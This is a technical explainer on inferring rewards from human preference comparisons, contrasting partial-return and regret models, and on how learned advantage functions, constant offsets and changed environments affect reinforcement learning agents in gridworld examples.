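The first is that people's answers contain no errors. Imagine a choice between a safe action, which always pays 0, and a risky one, which pays a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and -0.5 if the prize is 9, so it is the better choice only when the prize is 11. The table shows how people rank the three possible outcomes if they never make errors.

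| | Prize of 11 | Prize of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Better action | Risky | Safe |
| Ranking by partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Ranking by regret | Win and loss tied, then safe | Safe, then win and loss tied |

People who judge by partial return give the same answers in both cases, so no number of comparisons can show which action is better. Their answers only rank the outcomes, but the choice of action depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. Economists call this the difference between ordinal and cardinal utility. Regret that is not corrected for luck has the same weakness, because it also ranks the outcomes as win, safe, loss.

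If people make errors as the logistic formula predicts, the frequency of those errors contains the missing information, though it may be hard to extract. With a prize of 11, people wrongly choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons, and with a prize of 9, about once in 8,100. If all the amounts were divided by ten, people would choose the win 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, a difference that is much easier to detect. But this relies on people making errors exactly as the formula describes. Knox and colleagues called this reliance on errors an undesirable crutch, since researchers usually include noise to allow for human error.

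This kind of failure does not require randomness. Suppose an agent can leave a task immediately for a penalty of 10, or take a two-step detour that also ends it. If each detour step has a penalty of 4, the detour is better, with a total penalty of 8. If each has a penalty of 6, leaving immediately is better, because the detour's total is 12. In both cases, people who compare single steps without error prefer either detour step to leaving. Comparing two-step segments would reveal which option is better here, but Knox and colleagues showed how to construct a similar example for any fixed segment length.

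The second cause is the constant offset, which applies with or without errors. If every run from a given state has the same length, or the task never ends, adding a constant to the reward changes all returns equally and the best policy stays the same. If the agent can influence when the task ends, the constant matters. In the earlier example, raising the reward per step from -1 to +1 made it better to avoid the goal. Yet adding a constant doesn't change comparisons of equal-length segments. Knox and colleagues reported that, with both human and program-generated preferences, partial return performed catastrophically in grids with an end state unless they added a fix.

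Christiano and colleagues knew that the level of the score was arbitrary, so they shifted it to have an average of zero. They also removed variable-length runs from their tasks. In the original robotics tasks, a run ended when the robot fell over, and the team replaced this with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, they hid the end of each game from the agent. Their stated reason was that the end of a run can reveal information about the task. Knox and colleagues suggested that fixed lengths may have become common partly because partial return performs poorly without them.

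The third cause applies to one-step segments. Discounting affects only rewards after the first step, so comparing these segments gives no information about the discount factor γ. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while another gives no reward now and 3 on the next step. Waiting is better if γ is above one third. But people who judge single steps by partial return choose the immediate reward with probability logistic(1), or about 0.73, whatever γ is.

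People who judge by regret answer differently as the discount factor γ changes. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 2.7 and they prefer it with probability logistic(1.7), or 0.85. With γ = 0.1, waiting is worth 0.3 and the probability falls to 0.33. Their answers show which action is better, though they don't determine γ exactly. Researchers who rely on partial return must get γ elsewhere.

### A more optimistic result

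These failures seem to conflict with a 2023 paper by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* examines which changes to a reward leave a given source of data unchanged, and whether those changes matter for the reward's intended use. It proves the following for people who judge by return, leaving aside steps that cannot occur.

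| What people compare | Errors | What unlimited answers determine |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | Logistic | The reward of every step |
| Whole runs from the start states | Logistic | The reward, up to potential-based shaping with equal potential at all start states |
| Segments of any length | None | At best, the reward up to a positive factor. In some tasks, only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
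| Gambles between whole runs | None | The reward, up to the same shaping and a positive factor |

In the first row, partial return can determine the reward completely, but Knox and colleagues showed that it may not even determine the best policy. Both results are correct under their different assumptions.

The most important difference is that Skalse and colleagues allow people to compare segments of different lengths, including empty ones. An empty segment has a return of 0, so comparing one step with nothing shows whether the step's reward is positive or negative. In the corridor, people would choose nothing over a step with probability 0.73 if the reward is -1, and the step over nothing with the same probability if it is +1. This removes the constant offset. Comparing a one-step segment with a two-step segment also works, so people don't need to be shown an empty clip. But Knox and colleagues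 assumed equal lengths, which leaves the offset in place, as does showing people clips of a fixed duration.

Skalse and colleagues also treat the discount factor as known, so it does not have to be recovered from the preferences. In the first two rows, they assume logistic errors with a known amount of noise, and they warn that these results rely heavily on the exact form of the noise. When people make no errors, they conclude, as Knox and colleagues do, that comparisons give only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. Letting people compare gambles, such as the risky action as a whole with the safe one, supplies the missing information even when they make no errors. In the example above, people would choose the gamble with a prize of 11 and refuse the one with a prize of 9.

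All of these results assume that people judge by return. If they judge by regret, comparisons between segments of different lengths still remove the constant offset, but the score they determine is A*. Richer comparisons can therefore determine the score more exactly, but we can't tell from them whether it is the reward or A*.

Another of the team's theorems shows how much of the reward A* determines. It concerns an agent that chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βA*), where β sets how consistently it picks the best action. The agent's choices contain the same information as one-step regret comparisons within each state. They determine the reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that move reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. This is enough to find the best policy in the original task, but may not be enough in a task where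 actions have different effects.

### Signs that a score is an advantage

The highest optimal advantage is zero in every state, but the highest reward can differ between states. In the delivery task, the best immediate reward is 50 next to the destination and -1 on an ordinary stretch of road. A researcher can therefore check whether the highest score is the same in every state.

Checking that the maxima are equal is better than checking that they are zero, because the constant offset is arbitrary. Suppose a program shifts the corridor's advantages so that they average zero over the six possible steps, similar to the adjustment Christiano's team made. The optimal action then scores 0.83 in every state, so the maxima are still equal but no longer zero.

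If the maxima clearly differ, the score is unlikely to be an optimal advantage. If they are equal, it may be an advantage, but it may also be a reward that happens to have this property, like the reward in the corridor, which is -1 everywhere. The check also fails when people have compared actions only within each state, because the maxima then depend on offsets that the data do not determine. With limited data, the maxima are only approximately equal. Knox and colleagues found values close to but not exactly zero, even when a program had generated all the answers from regret and the data included steps after the end of the task.

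Another possible sign of an advantage function is a score that anticipates later rewards. An advantage is higher for a step towards the goal than for a step away from it, even if neither step earns a reward. Christiano and colleagues seem to describe such a score in their tentative explanation of why training with 1,400 comparisons worked better than training on the true reward. But the program that made those comparisons always chose the clip with more true reward, so its choices followed partial return exactly.

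If the learned score did rise before rewards arrived, that is only weak evidence that it is an advantage, because this can happen even when nobody judges clips by regret. One plausible reason is that each preference applies to a whole clip rather than to individual moments. If a robot usually leans forward just before it gains speed, clips with a high total reward contain both, and a network trained on limited data may assign some of the reward to leaning.

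A better example from the same experiments is Enduro, a racing game in which the agent has to pass other cars. Random exploration rarely achieves this, and training with program-generated answers had similar difficulty. Training with human answers worked better, which Christiano's team attributed to people tending to reward any progress towards passing cars. We would expect this tendency if people consider where a clip leads, as they do under the regret model. However, this was a single training run, and the explanation is the team's interpretation. The team also reported that human answers did better than program-generated ones with a simulated four-legged robot, but they had told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, so this result is weak evidence of how people judge without such instructions.

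A stronger test would change the task's layout while keeping the reward the same, for example by moving the corridor's goal to the left end. A score that represents the reward should predict people's answers equally well in the new layout. A score that represents the old advantages would still predict that people prefer walking right, but people who judge by regret would now prefer walking left.

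## Using the exact advantage function as a reward

Suppose people judge by regret, and unlimited comparisons have produced the optimal advantage function A* exactly, with no offset. A programmer who wrongly believes people judge by partial return then uses A* as the reward for a reinforcement learning algorithm. This mistake does almost no harm if the agent stays in the environment where people made their comparisons, but if the environment changes, the agent can fail at a task it would have learned with the true reward.

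### Why the best policy survives

Knox and colleagues explained the harmless case with a theorem that applies to any reward function. If the highest reward in every state is 0, the best action in each state is the one with the highest reward. The proof has three steps:

1. No reward is positive, so no return is positive either, and V*(s) is at most 0.
2. Every state has an action with a reward of 0. An agent that always chooses such an action has a return of 0, so V*(s) is also at least 0, which makes it exactly 0.
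3. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which is 0. This gives Q*(s, a) = r(s, a), so the action with the highest reward also has the highest value.

The optimal advantage function meets the condition, because the best action in every state has an advantage of 0. An agent that receives A* as its reward therefore learns to choose the actions with the highest A*, which are the optimal actions of the original task. In the corridor, steps to the right have an advantage of 0 and all other steps have a negative advantage, so the agent walks to the goal.

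The discount factor γ no longer matters, because it only multiplies a value of 0, so training with the wrong γ still produces the right policy. For example, the agent in the corridor walks right even with γ = 0, where the true reward gave it no reason to.

A* depends on the discount factor used to define it, as in the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 on the next step. It therefore already reflects people's patience, and training with a different discount factor does not change A*.

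### The advantage as a shaped reward

Another way to reach the same result is through potential-based shaping. If the potential of each state is its optimal value, the shaped reward is

r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) - V*(s)

The first two terms average to Q*(s, a) over the possible next states, so the whole expression averages to Q*(s, a) - V*(s), which is A*(s, a). In a deterministic task, each action has only one possible next state, so A* equals the shaped reward.

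Ng and his co-authors had already recommended this potential in 1999, because it makes every state value 0 and leaves the agent little to learn. We can see the effect with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Suppose all estimates start at 0 and each update replaces the old estimate completely. With A* as the reward, the agent in the corridor only has to try each of the six possible steps once to get every action value right. With the true reward, it may need longer, because information about the goal has to spread backwards from state to state over several visits. For example, if the agent walks straight to the goal and then tries the other three steps, both actions in state 1 have an estimate of -1, even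 though walking right is better than pushing against the wall.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 random grid worlds, which resembled the delivery task but varied in size, objects and rewards. For each grid, a program generated 100,000 error-free preferences based on regret, and they used the standard fit to estimate A*. They then ran Q-learning for 1,600 episodes with each of three rewards. The agent learned fastest with the exact A*, second fastest with the estimate and slowest with the true reward. Both differences were significant (p < 0.00003).

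The comparison somewhat favours the advantage functions. Knox's team chose the settings for Q-learning by testing them on ten learned advantage functions, and did not report tuning them for the true reward. The estimates also started at 0, which is the correct state value when A* is the reward but usually not under the true reward. Still, the theory predicts the same ranking. The team suggested that this kind of shaping may help explain why methods based on partial return work well even though people don't seem to judge by partial return.

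If the programmer knew that the score was A*, reinforcement learning would be unnecessary, because choosing the action with the highest score is optimal from the first step. Training with A* as a reward eventually leads to the same behaviour, but it takes computing time, and the agent has to make mistakes in the environment to learn which actions are best, even though the scores already contain that information. A robot could break something while learning. Some search may still be needed if there are too many actions to score one by one, but the agent never has to consider what happens after the next step.

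### An exception without discounting

The argument has a gap when γ = 1. Imagine a state with two actions. "Stay" has a reward of 0 and leaves the agent where it is, while "exit" has a reward of 50 and ends the task. The best return is 50, so V* is 50. Staying once costs nothing, because the agent can still exit afterwards:

Q*(stay) = 0 + 50 = 50, so A*(stay) = 0

Q*(exit) = 50 + 0 = 50, so A*(exit) = 0

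With A* as the reward, an agent that stays forever gets a return of 0, and no other behavior does better. Under the true reward, it also gets 0, but it could have gotten 50.

The theorem about rewards with a maximum of 0 still holds here, but there is a gap in the step from A* back to the original task. In their proof, Knox and colleagues treat a policy as optimal if it always chooses an action with the highest Q*. This is equivalent to the usual definition with discounting, but without it, an agent can put off the reward forever even though every action it chooses has the highest Q*. The shaping theorem avoids this problem by assuming that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.

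In an undiscounted, deterministic task, an agent can go round a loop forever with an advantage of 0 at every step only if the loop's total reward is 0. This is because the advantages along a segment add up to its partial return plus its change in state value, and that change is 0 for a loop, which starts and ends in the same state. The corridor has no such loop, because every step has a reward of -1. The random grids could have had some, since a coin exactly cancels the penalty for a step and up to a fifth of the cells contained coins. For example, an agent could move back and forth between two neighbouring coins for a total reward of 0.

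Knox's team avoided endless loops in its calculations by using a discount factor of 0.999. With this value, staying has an advantage of 0.999 × 50 - 50 = -0.05, so exiting is the only optimal action. But people who judge by this advantage would prefer exiting to staying only 51% of the time, so it would take many comparisons to detect the difference. Choosing at random between tied actions also prevents endless loops, because the agent eventually exits.

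People probably would not be indifferent here. Most would presumably prefer a clip in which the agent collects 50 to one in which it waits, and if so, they are not following the undiscounted regret model.

### When the environment changes

A* is specific to one layout, as we saw when the goal moved to the other end of the corridor. An agent with A* as its reward can get stuck permanently if the layout changes.

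Suppose an agent at a fork can reach the goal in one step through a door or in three steps along a one-way path. Every step has a reward of -1. Taking the door is the better choice, so its advantage is 0, while entering the path has an advantage of -3 - (-1) = -2. The two remaining steps on the path each have an advantage of 0 because the agent can only continue.

Now somebody blocks the door, so an agent that pushes it stays at the fork. The table shows what each choice earns.

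| Choice at the fork | Total true reward | Total reward using the old A* |
|---|---|---|
| Push the blocked door forever | Minus infinity | 0 |
| Take the path | -3 | -2 |

An agent with the true reward takes the path. An agent with the old A* as its reward pushes the door forever, because each push earns 0 and taking the path earns -2.

More training in the new environment does not help. The theorem about rewards with a maximum of 0 does not depend on where actions lead, so it applies to the old A* in any environment with the same states and actions. Choosing the action with the highest old advantage is therefore still an optimal policy under this reward, however the environment has changed. The property that made the mistake harmless in the old environment also prevents the agent from adapting to the new one.

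The old A* still works as a reward after some changes to the environment. If somebody makes the path longer instead of blocking the door, the old advantage of -2 is no longer accurate, but the door is still the best choice. The old A* fails when an action that used to be optimal no longer is.

The failure occurs because A*(s, a) is a single number for each action, and the door's number was computed as if the door led to the goal. Shaping alone would not cause it, since potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under any transition function. If the programmer had stored the reward and the potential separately, the shaped reward for pushing the blocked door would be -1 + V*(fork) - V*(fork) = -1. The path would still total -2, so the agent would take it rather than push forever.

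A learned score that also depends on the next state does not automatically solve this. In the original environment, pushing the door never leaves the agent at the fork, so the comparisons don't determine how to score that step. Skalse and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, with true rewards of 1 and -1. Rewards of 100 and -100 have the same average, and therefore lead to the same action values. If the probability of the first outcome rises to 0.6, the true average reward rises to 0.2, but the average under rewards of 100 and -100 rises to 20. Under rewards of -100 and 100, it falls to -20.

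More generally, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old action values perfectly can have any average. The same applies to rewards inferred from anything that can be calculated from those values, including A*. This is a worst case that depends on rewards varying with the next state. A sensible learning program may well choose a less extreme reward, but the data do not guarantee that it will.

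One could object that a blocked door should count as a different state from an open one. The old A* would then not be wrong, because the environment would follow the same rules as before. But if people never compared behaviour in front of a blocked door, the program has no data on that state and has to estimate its advantages from similar ones. The most similar state is the fork with the door open, where pushing has the highest score. The reward is easier to estimate because it is still -1 per step.

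People can correct the score by making new comparisons. With the door blocked, pushing it has an advantage of -1 and taking the path has an advantage of 0, so people who judge by regret prefer the first step on the path to a push with probability logistic(1), or about 0.73. But the programmer must first notice the change, and must collect new comparisons each time the best behaviour changes.

### The same problem in learning from demonstrations

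Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour instead of from comparisons. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) showed in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it too can produce an advantage function, and tested what happens when the environment changes.

Their method trains two models against each other. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a policy, while the policy learns to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The classifier gives each step the following probability of coming from the expert, where f is a learned score and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s:

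D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s) )

When the policy matches the expert, the classifier cannot distinguish their actions, so D is one half. Then exp(f(s, a)) equals π(a|s), so f(s, a) is the logarithm of the expert's probability of choosing that action. If the expert also values some randomness in its choices, as the method assumes, this logarithm is the optimal advantage with the value of randomness included. For example, if there are two equally good actions, each has a probability of one half and a score of log(0.5) = -0.69 rather than 0.

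Fu and colleagues called this score an entangled reward, because it rates each action by what the best policy would do in the training environment. To separate the reward from the environment, they replaced the score with

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) - h(s)

Here g is meant to learn the reward and h the potential. Since g depends only on the current state, it gives every action in that state the same score, so information about where an action leads has to go into h. After training, the programmer keeps g and discards h.

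The team proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and all its states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The corridor's states are all linked because the agent can step from state 1 to 1 or 2, from state 2 to 1 or 3, and from state 3 to 2 or the goal. The chessboard from the previous section does not meet this condition, because the agent can only move from white squares to black ones and back.

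The fork example does not meet this condition either. Any reward for being at the fork counts equally for the door and the path, so we cannot infer that reward from the expert's choice between them. If g is 0 at the fork, pushing the blocked door forever is again the best policy. If the agent could also wait in each place, all the states would be linked, and the expert's reluctance to wait at the fork would show that spending time there is penalized.

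Fu and colleagues also stated that only rewards that depend on the state alone can work under all dynamics. This claim is too strong if rewards may depend on the next state, because a reward with potential-based shaping also works under all dynamics if the potential is evaluated at the state the agent actually reaches. Their warning does apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action.

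They compared the two versions of their method in three kinds of task, with experts that were themselves programs trained on the true reward:

- In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, the version with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, while the other version recovered a shaped advantage. When the team changed the transition probabilities, the state-only reward still led to optimal behaviour. The advantage was only marginally better than choosing actions at random.
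- In a maze, the agent had to go around the left side of a wall during training and around the right side in the test. Only the state-only reward consistently led it to the goal. The other rewards encouraged it to follow the old route, which was now blocked.
- A simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and the team then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, for an average score of 130. Training on the true reward gave 316. A policy copied directly from the original robot scored -59 and did not move forward at all.

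The maze task resembles the blocked-door case, and the agent failed in the same way. The robot task shows that a transferred reward can be useful without being perfect. These results are averages over at most five runs, in tasks where a state-only reward was suitable.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. When the environment stayed the same, the state-only version scored 892 on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version. A state-only reward also cannot penalize actions themselves, for example for the energy a robot uses.

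### Learning from more than one environment

Another way to separate the reward from the environment is to collect data in several environments. Suppose people who judge by regret compare behaviour at the fork both before and after somebody blocks the door. With the door open, their answers show that it is better than the path by 2. With the door blocked, pushing it returns the agent to the same state, so the state values cancel and the advantage of a push is simply its reward:

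A*(push) = r + V*(fork) - V*(fork) = r = -1

Since going through the open door also takes one step with a reward of -1, the path must have a total reward of -3. Neither layout alone is enough to infer this. The answers still don't determine how the -3 is divided among the three steps, but this matters only if the path itself changes.

The general argument is similar. If rewards depend only on the state and action, the advantages from one environment determine the reward up to shaping. A wrong reward can fit the data from two environments only if some potential Φ₁ in the first and some potential Φ₂ in the second change the reward by the same amount for every state and action:

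γE₁(Φ₁(s′)) - Φ₁(s) = γE₂(Φ₂(s′)) - Φ₂(s)

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next states in each environment. If the two environments are different enough, only constant potentials satisfy this equation, so the data determine the reward up to a constant.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out when two or three experts with the same reward provide enough information. The experts can act in environments with different transitions, or in the same environment with different discount factors. Using different discount factors would be hard with human judges, because researchers would have to know how much each person discounts the future.

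The environments also need to differ in ways that help the learned reward transfer. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures this difference with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The first angle between two environments is always 0, because a constant added to the reward can't be detected in either one. The larger the second angle, the better the learned reward transfers. If the two environments are nearly the same, all the angles are small, and a second set of demonstrations adds little information.

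*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments. This is useful when environments are easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect. For instance, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

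The method first asks the expert for demonstrations in each environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It estimates this by calculating how much small changes in the reward would change the best policy in each environment. Shaping doesn't change the best policy in an environment, so no number of demonstrations there can reveal the shaping.

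Villin and colleagues proved that, after the first phase, the largest loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. If the expert is worse than assumed, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

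All of these methods learn from demonstrations. Exact regret comparisons contain similar information about the reward, so the argument about combining environments should apply to them too. It is less clear whether this would work with real people, because they would have to recognise the best behaviour in every new environment.

### Rewards from human comparisons on other maps

In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues tested whether rewards learned from people's comparisons in the delivery study worked on other maps. They split the comparisons into between 1 and 100 equal parts and learned two rewards from each part, one with the partial return model and one with the regret model. They calculated the best policy for each learned reward on 100 new maps with different layouts but the same true rewards for roads, coins and other objects.

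The two models performed similarly for four of the seven training set sizes, and the regret model did better for the other three. With about 90 or 360 comparisons, the partial return model failed to produce a near-optimal policy roughly twice as often as the regret model. None of the differences was statistically significant (p > 0.2), whereas on the original map the regret model did significantly better at four of the five sizes tested. For the larger training sets, the test on new maps had little chance of detecting a difference, because dividing the data into five parts gives only five rewards per model.

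In this experiment, the regret model's algorithm searched for a reward that was a weighted sum of features and calculated the regret from it, instead of using A* as a reward. A later section describes this method. Such a reward can give a coin the same score on every map. But the optimal advantage of driving onto a coin depends on where the van is and where it has to go, so a table of advantages for the original map would be useless on a new one.

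## Estimation errors and the bias towards or against ending a task

The last section assumed that the comparisons had produced the optimal advantage function exactly. A real fit only approximates it, and the highest score in a state is rarely 0. One reason is that comparisons of equal-length segments don't determine the constant offset, so the loss doesn't favour a score of 0 for the best action over a score of 3 or -5. The other is that data is limited. Some states appear in few comparisons, so their estimates are rougher and the highest score differs somewhat from state to state.

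An offset does not affect greedy use, in which the agent picks the action with the highest score in each state. But under reward use, a reinforcement learning algorithm adds up the scores over time, so an agent that can influence how long the task lasts can also influence how often it collects the offset.

### How an offset changes behaviour

The table shows what the agent in the corridor earns if its reward is the optimal advantage plus an offset, without discounting.

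| | No offset | Offset of +0.5 | Offset of +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step right | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Push against the wall | -1 | -0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step left | -2 | -1.5 | -0.5 |
| Step left, then back to the right | -2 | -1 | 1 |
| Walk from state 1 to the goal | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

With an offset of +0.5, every push and every detour still lowers the return, so the agent walks to the goal. With +1.5, pushing against the wall earns 0.5 a step. Nine pushes earn as much as the whole walk to the goal, and the agent can keep pushing, so it never finishes. All three columns predict the same answers for segments of equal length, so the loss does not reveal the problem. An agent that acts greedily moves right in every case.

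The behaviour changes at an offset of 1. As the last section showed, the advantages along a loop in an undiscounted, deterministic task add up to the loop's true reward. With an offset c, this becomes

score of a loop = true reward of the loop + c × number of steps

Every loop in the corridor has a true reward of -1 per step, so it earns c - 1 per step. More generally, A* is the true reward with potential-based shaping, so training on A* + c leads to the same best policy as training on the true reward plus c. An offset of +1.5 is therefore the same mistake as changing the corridor's reward from -1 to +0.5 per step.

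How large an offset a task can tolerate depends on how much reward the agent loses by looping. In the corridor, the margin is 1 per step. In a grid where the agent can move back and forth between two neighbouring coins for a total reward of 0, there is no margin, so any positive offset makes looping better than finishing. Discounting reduces the problem because it limits the total reward from an endless loop. With an offset of +1.5, the agent in the corridor walks to the goal if γ is below about 0.76.

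Negative offsets cause the opposite problem. Suppose a robot should patrol a building forever. Each step of the patrol has a reward of 0, and leaving through an exit has a penalty of 2 and ends the task. The advantage is 0 for patrolling and -2 for leaving. With an offset of -0.1, each step of the patrol scores -0.1 and leaving scores -2.1, so after 21 steps the patrol has cost as much as leaving. With discounting, patrolling forever has a return of -0.1 / (1 - γ), and leaving is better if

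0.1 / (1 - γ) > 2.1

This is true whenever γ is above about 0.95. With γ = 0.999, the value Knox's team used in its calculations, even an offset of -0.003 makes the robot leave.

A negative offset can also lead an agent to end a task in the wrong way. Suppose the delivery van is ten moves from its destination and next to a sheep. Nine moves at -1 and a delivery worth 50 total 41, while hitting the sheep gives -50. An offset of -11 per move changes these totals to -69 and -61, so the best policy is to hit the sheep.

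### The loop hypothesis

Knox and colleagues investigated when greedy use and reward use of the same learned advantage lead to different results. They found that the answer depends on the best loop, meaning the loop with the highest total score. If that total is positive, an agent trained on the score never ends the task, because it can repeat the loop for unlimited reward. If it is negative, the agent does end the task, because otherwise its losses would grow without limit. Whether this is good depends on what the agent should be doing:

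| | The best policy ends the task | The best policy never ends the task |
|---|---|---|
| Best loop has a positive total | Greedy use does as well or better | Reward use does as well or better |
| Best loop has a negative total | Reward use does as well or better | Greedy use does as well or better |

The preprint of the 2023 paper puts the two methods in each other's cells, which contradicts the paper's own explanation and is probably a mistake. For example, in the corridor with an offset of +1.5, the best loop is positive and only greedy use reaches the goal.

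The last section described using a learned advantage as a reward as a wasteful way to reach the same policy, but it can do better than acting greedily when the learned advantage ranks actions wrongly. Suppose the comparisons in the corridor were few, and the program scores a push at -0.1, a step right from state 1 at -0.2, and each of the other steps right at -0.1. A greedy agent pushes against the wall forever. An agent trained on these scores as rewards loses 0.1 with every push, so it goes to the goal instead, for a total of -0.4. Looking ahead corrects the error here, but only because pushing has a negative score. If we add 0.5 to every score, both agents push forever.

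To test the hypothesis, the team used 90 small grid worlds, three or five cells high and one or two cells wide. In 60 of them, an ordinary step had a reward of -1 and the best policy was to end the task. In the other 30, an ordinary step had a reward of +1 and the best policy was to keep moving forever. A program generated preferences based on regret. For each grid, the team varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the segments (one or two steps) and whether the program made errors, which gave 1,080 runs.

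The two uses performed differently in only 75 runs, and the hypothesis correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of these. In the other two, both uses were close to optimal and the difference was small.

This is not quite an independent test, because the hypothesis came from a detailed analysis of 90 small grids, apparently the same ones. The 12 runs on each grid probably resemble each other too. However, the hypothesis follows almost directly from the definition of return, so a failure would have been surprising. The more informative result may be that in 93% of the runs it made no difference whether the program used the score greedily or as a reward. It is hard to know whether this would hold for larger tasks, which have many more loops, one of which may have a positive total by chance.

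The hypothesis assumes deterministic transitions, because an agent can't be sure of completing a loop if chance affects where it goes. For tasks with random transitions, Knox and his co-authors suggested replacing the best loop with the highest long-run average score per step that any policy can achieve. Discounting should weaken the effects.

### What determines the sign of the best loop

Knox's team could not explain why the best loop is positive in some runs and negative in others. They therefore warned designers against relying on it to predict whether an agent will seek or avoid the end of a task.

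The formula for loops explains part of this. The sign depends on the loop's true reward and on the offset. The comparisons don't determine the offset, so it must come from details of the fitting program, such as where the scores start. Suppose the program keeps a table with one score for each step, sets them all to 0 and then improves them by plain gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the scores slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. When somebody prefers one segment to another of the same length, the program raises the scores in the first and lowers those in the second by the same total amount, so the average over the whole table stays at 0.

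In the corridor, an average of 0 requires an offset of 0.83, which is below 1, so the agent reaches the goal. Suppose a pit replaces the wall, so that a step left from state 1 has a reward of -10 and ends the task. The best policy is still to walk right, but the advantage of stepping left from state 1 is now -10 - (-3) = -7. The six advantages add up to -11, so an average of 0 requires an offset of 1.83. The agent then receives 1.83 for a step right from state 1 and -0.17 for the step back, so it walks back and forth forever. The pit doesn't change the advantages of these two steps, but its very low advantage raises the offset added to every step.

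This can only be part of the explanation. Knox's team used Adam, a version of gradient descent that scales the change to each score separately, so the average can drift away from 0. In a neural network, the scores of different steps also share parameters, so changing one score affects many others.

A second possible cause is that comparisons contain little information about the size of very large differences. In the 30 grids where the best policy never ends the task, continuing forever is worth about 1,000 with γ = 0.999, while ending the task earns at most 10, so the advantage of ending it is about -990. A program that judges by regret almost always chooses to continue, and would do so just as reliably if the advantage were -20. The learned penalty for ending the task is therefore likely to be much smaller than the true one, and a smaller negative offset is enough to outweigh it.

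### Including steps after the end

Knox and colleagues' preferred remedy is to let segments run past the end of the task. The agent stays in the end state, where every further step has a reward of 0. This makes the offset visible in people's answers, because segments of the same length can contain different numbers of real steps.

For example, one two-step segment in the corridor goes from state 1 to state 3. Another goes from state 3 to the goal and stays there for one step. Both are optimal, so people who judge by regret choose each half the time. If the score of the step after the end is fixed at 0 and the learned score of every other step is offset by c, the segments total 2c and c, which are equal only if c = 0. With an offset of 1.5, the model would wrongly predict that people prefer the first segment 82% of the time.

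The method also works if people judge by partial return. They then prefer the second segment with probability logistic(1), or 0.73, because it contains one penalty instead of two. The score that fits this preference is -1 per step, the true reward. A programmer can therefore include these steps without knowing which model people follow.

The team tested this with 30 random grid worlds, three-step segments and program-generated preferences based on regret. In one condition, segments could continue after the end of the task. In the other, the program discarded any segment that ended early and drew a new one. Including steps after the end of the task moved the highest score in each state closer to 0 at every training set size (p < 10⁻⁷ with error-free preferences), and the effect grew with the number of comparisons.

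The preprint reports the effect on performance inconsistently. According to the main text, greedy use is not noticeably affected, and the appendix adds that reward use performs poorly without the extra steps. But the figure captions report a significant improvement for greedy use at every training set size except the smallest, and almost none for reward use. The captions probably swap the two methods, since a constant offset cannot affect greedy use. The slides for the team's 2024 conference talk also support the main text. In them, Knox and colleagues warned that constant shifts can catastrophically change the best policy when task length varies, and presented the extra steps as a way to reduce this problem.

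Knox's team concluded that even with the extra steps, the learned score still often has an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task. A small remaining error can matter because, as in the patrol example, an agent that barely discounts the future adds it up over hundreds of steps. It is also unclear from the experiment how real people would respond to clips in which nothing happens after the task ends. Some might treat the empty steps as wasted time, which would bring back an offset.

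### Shifting the scores or fixing the length

A more direct solution is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state:

shifted score(s, a) = g(s, a) - maxₐ′ g(s, a′)

The best action then scores exactly 0 everywhere. By the theorem in the last section, an agent trained on the shifted scores learns the same policy as a greedy agent. Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds and found no difference in performance between the two agents.

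They nevertheless advised against the shift, because it can seriously harm the agent's performance if people judge by partial return. In that case, the learned score in the corridor is the same for every step, and shifting it makes every score 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to reach the goal. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 on the next step, the shift reduces the 3 to 0 because it is the only reward available in its state, so the agent takes the 1. In effect, the shift makes the agent ignore future rewards, which is right when the learned score is an advantage function but usually wrong when it is a reward.

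A programmer who is certain that people judge by regret still has little reason to shift the scores, because choosing the highest-scoring action in each state gives the same policy without reinforcement learning.

The third remedy is to give every run the same length, so that an offset changes all returns equally. Christiano's team did this, and a 2022 imitation learning library by Gleave and colleagues also uses fixed-length tasks.

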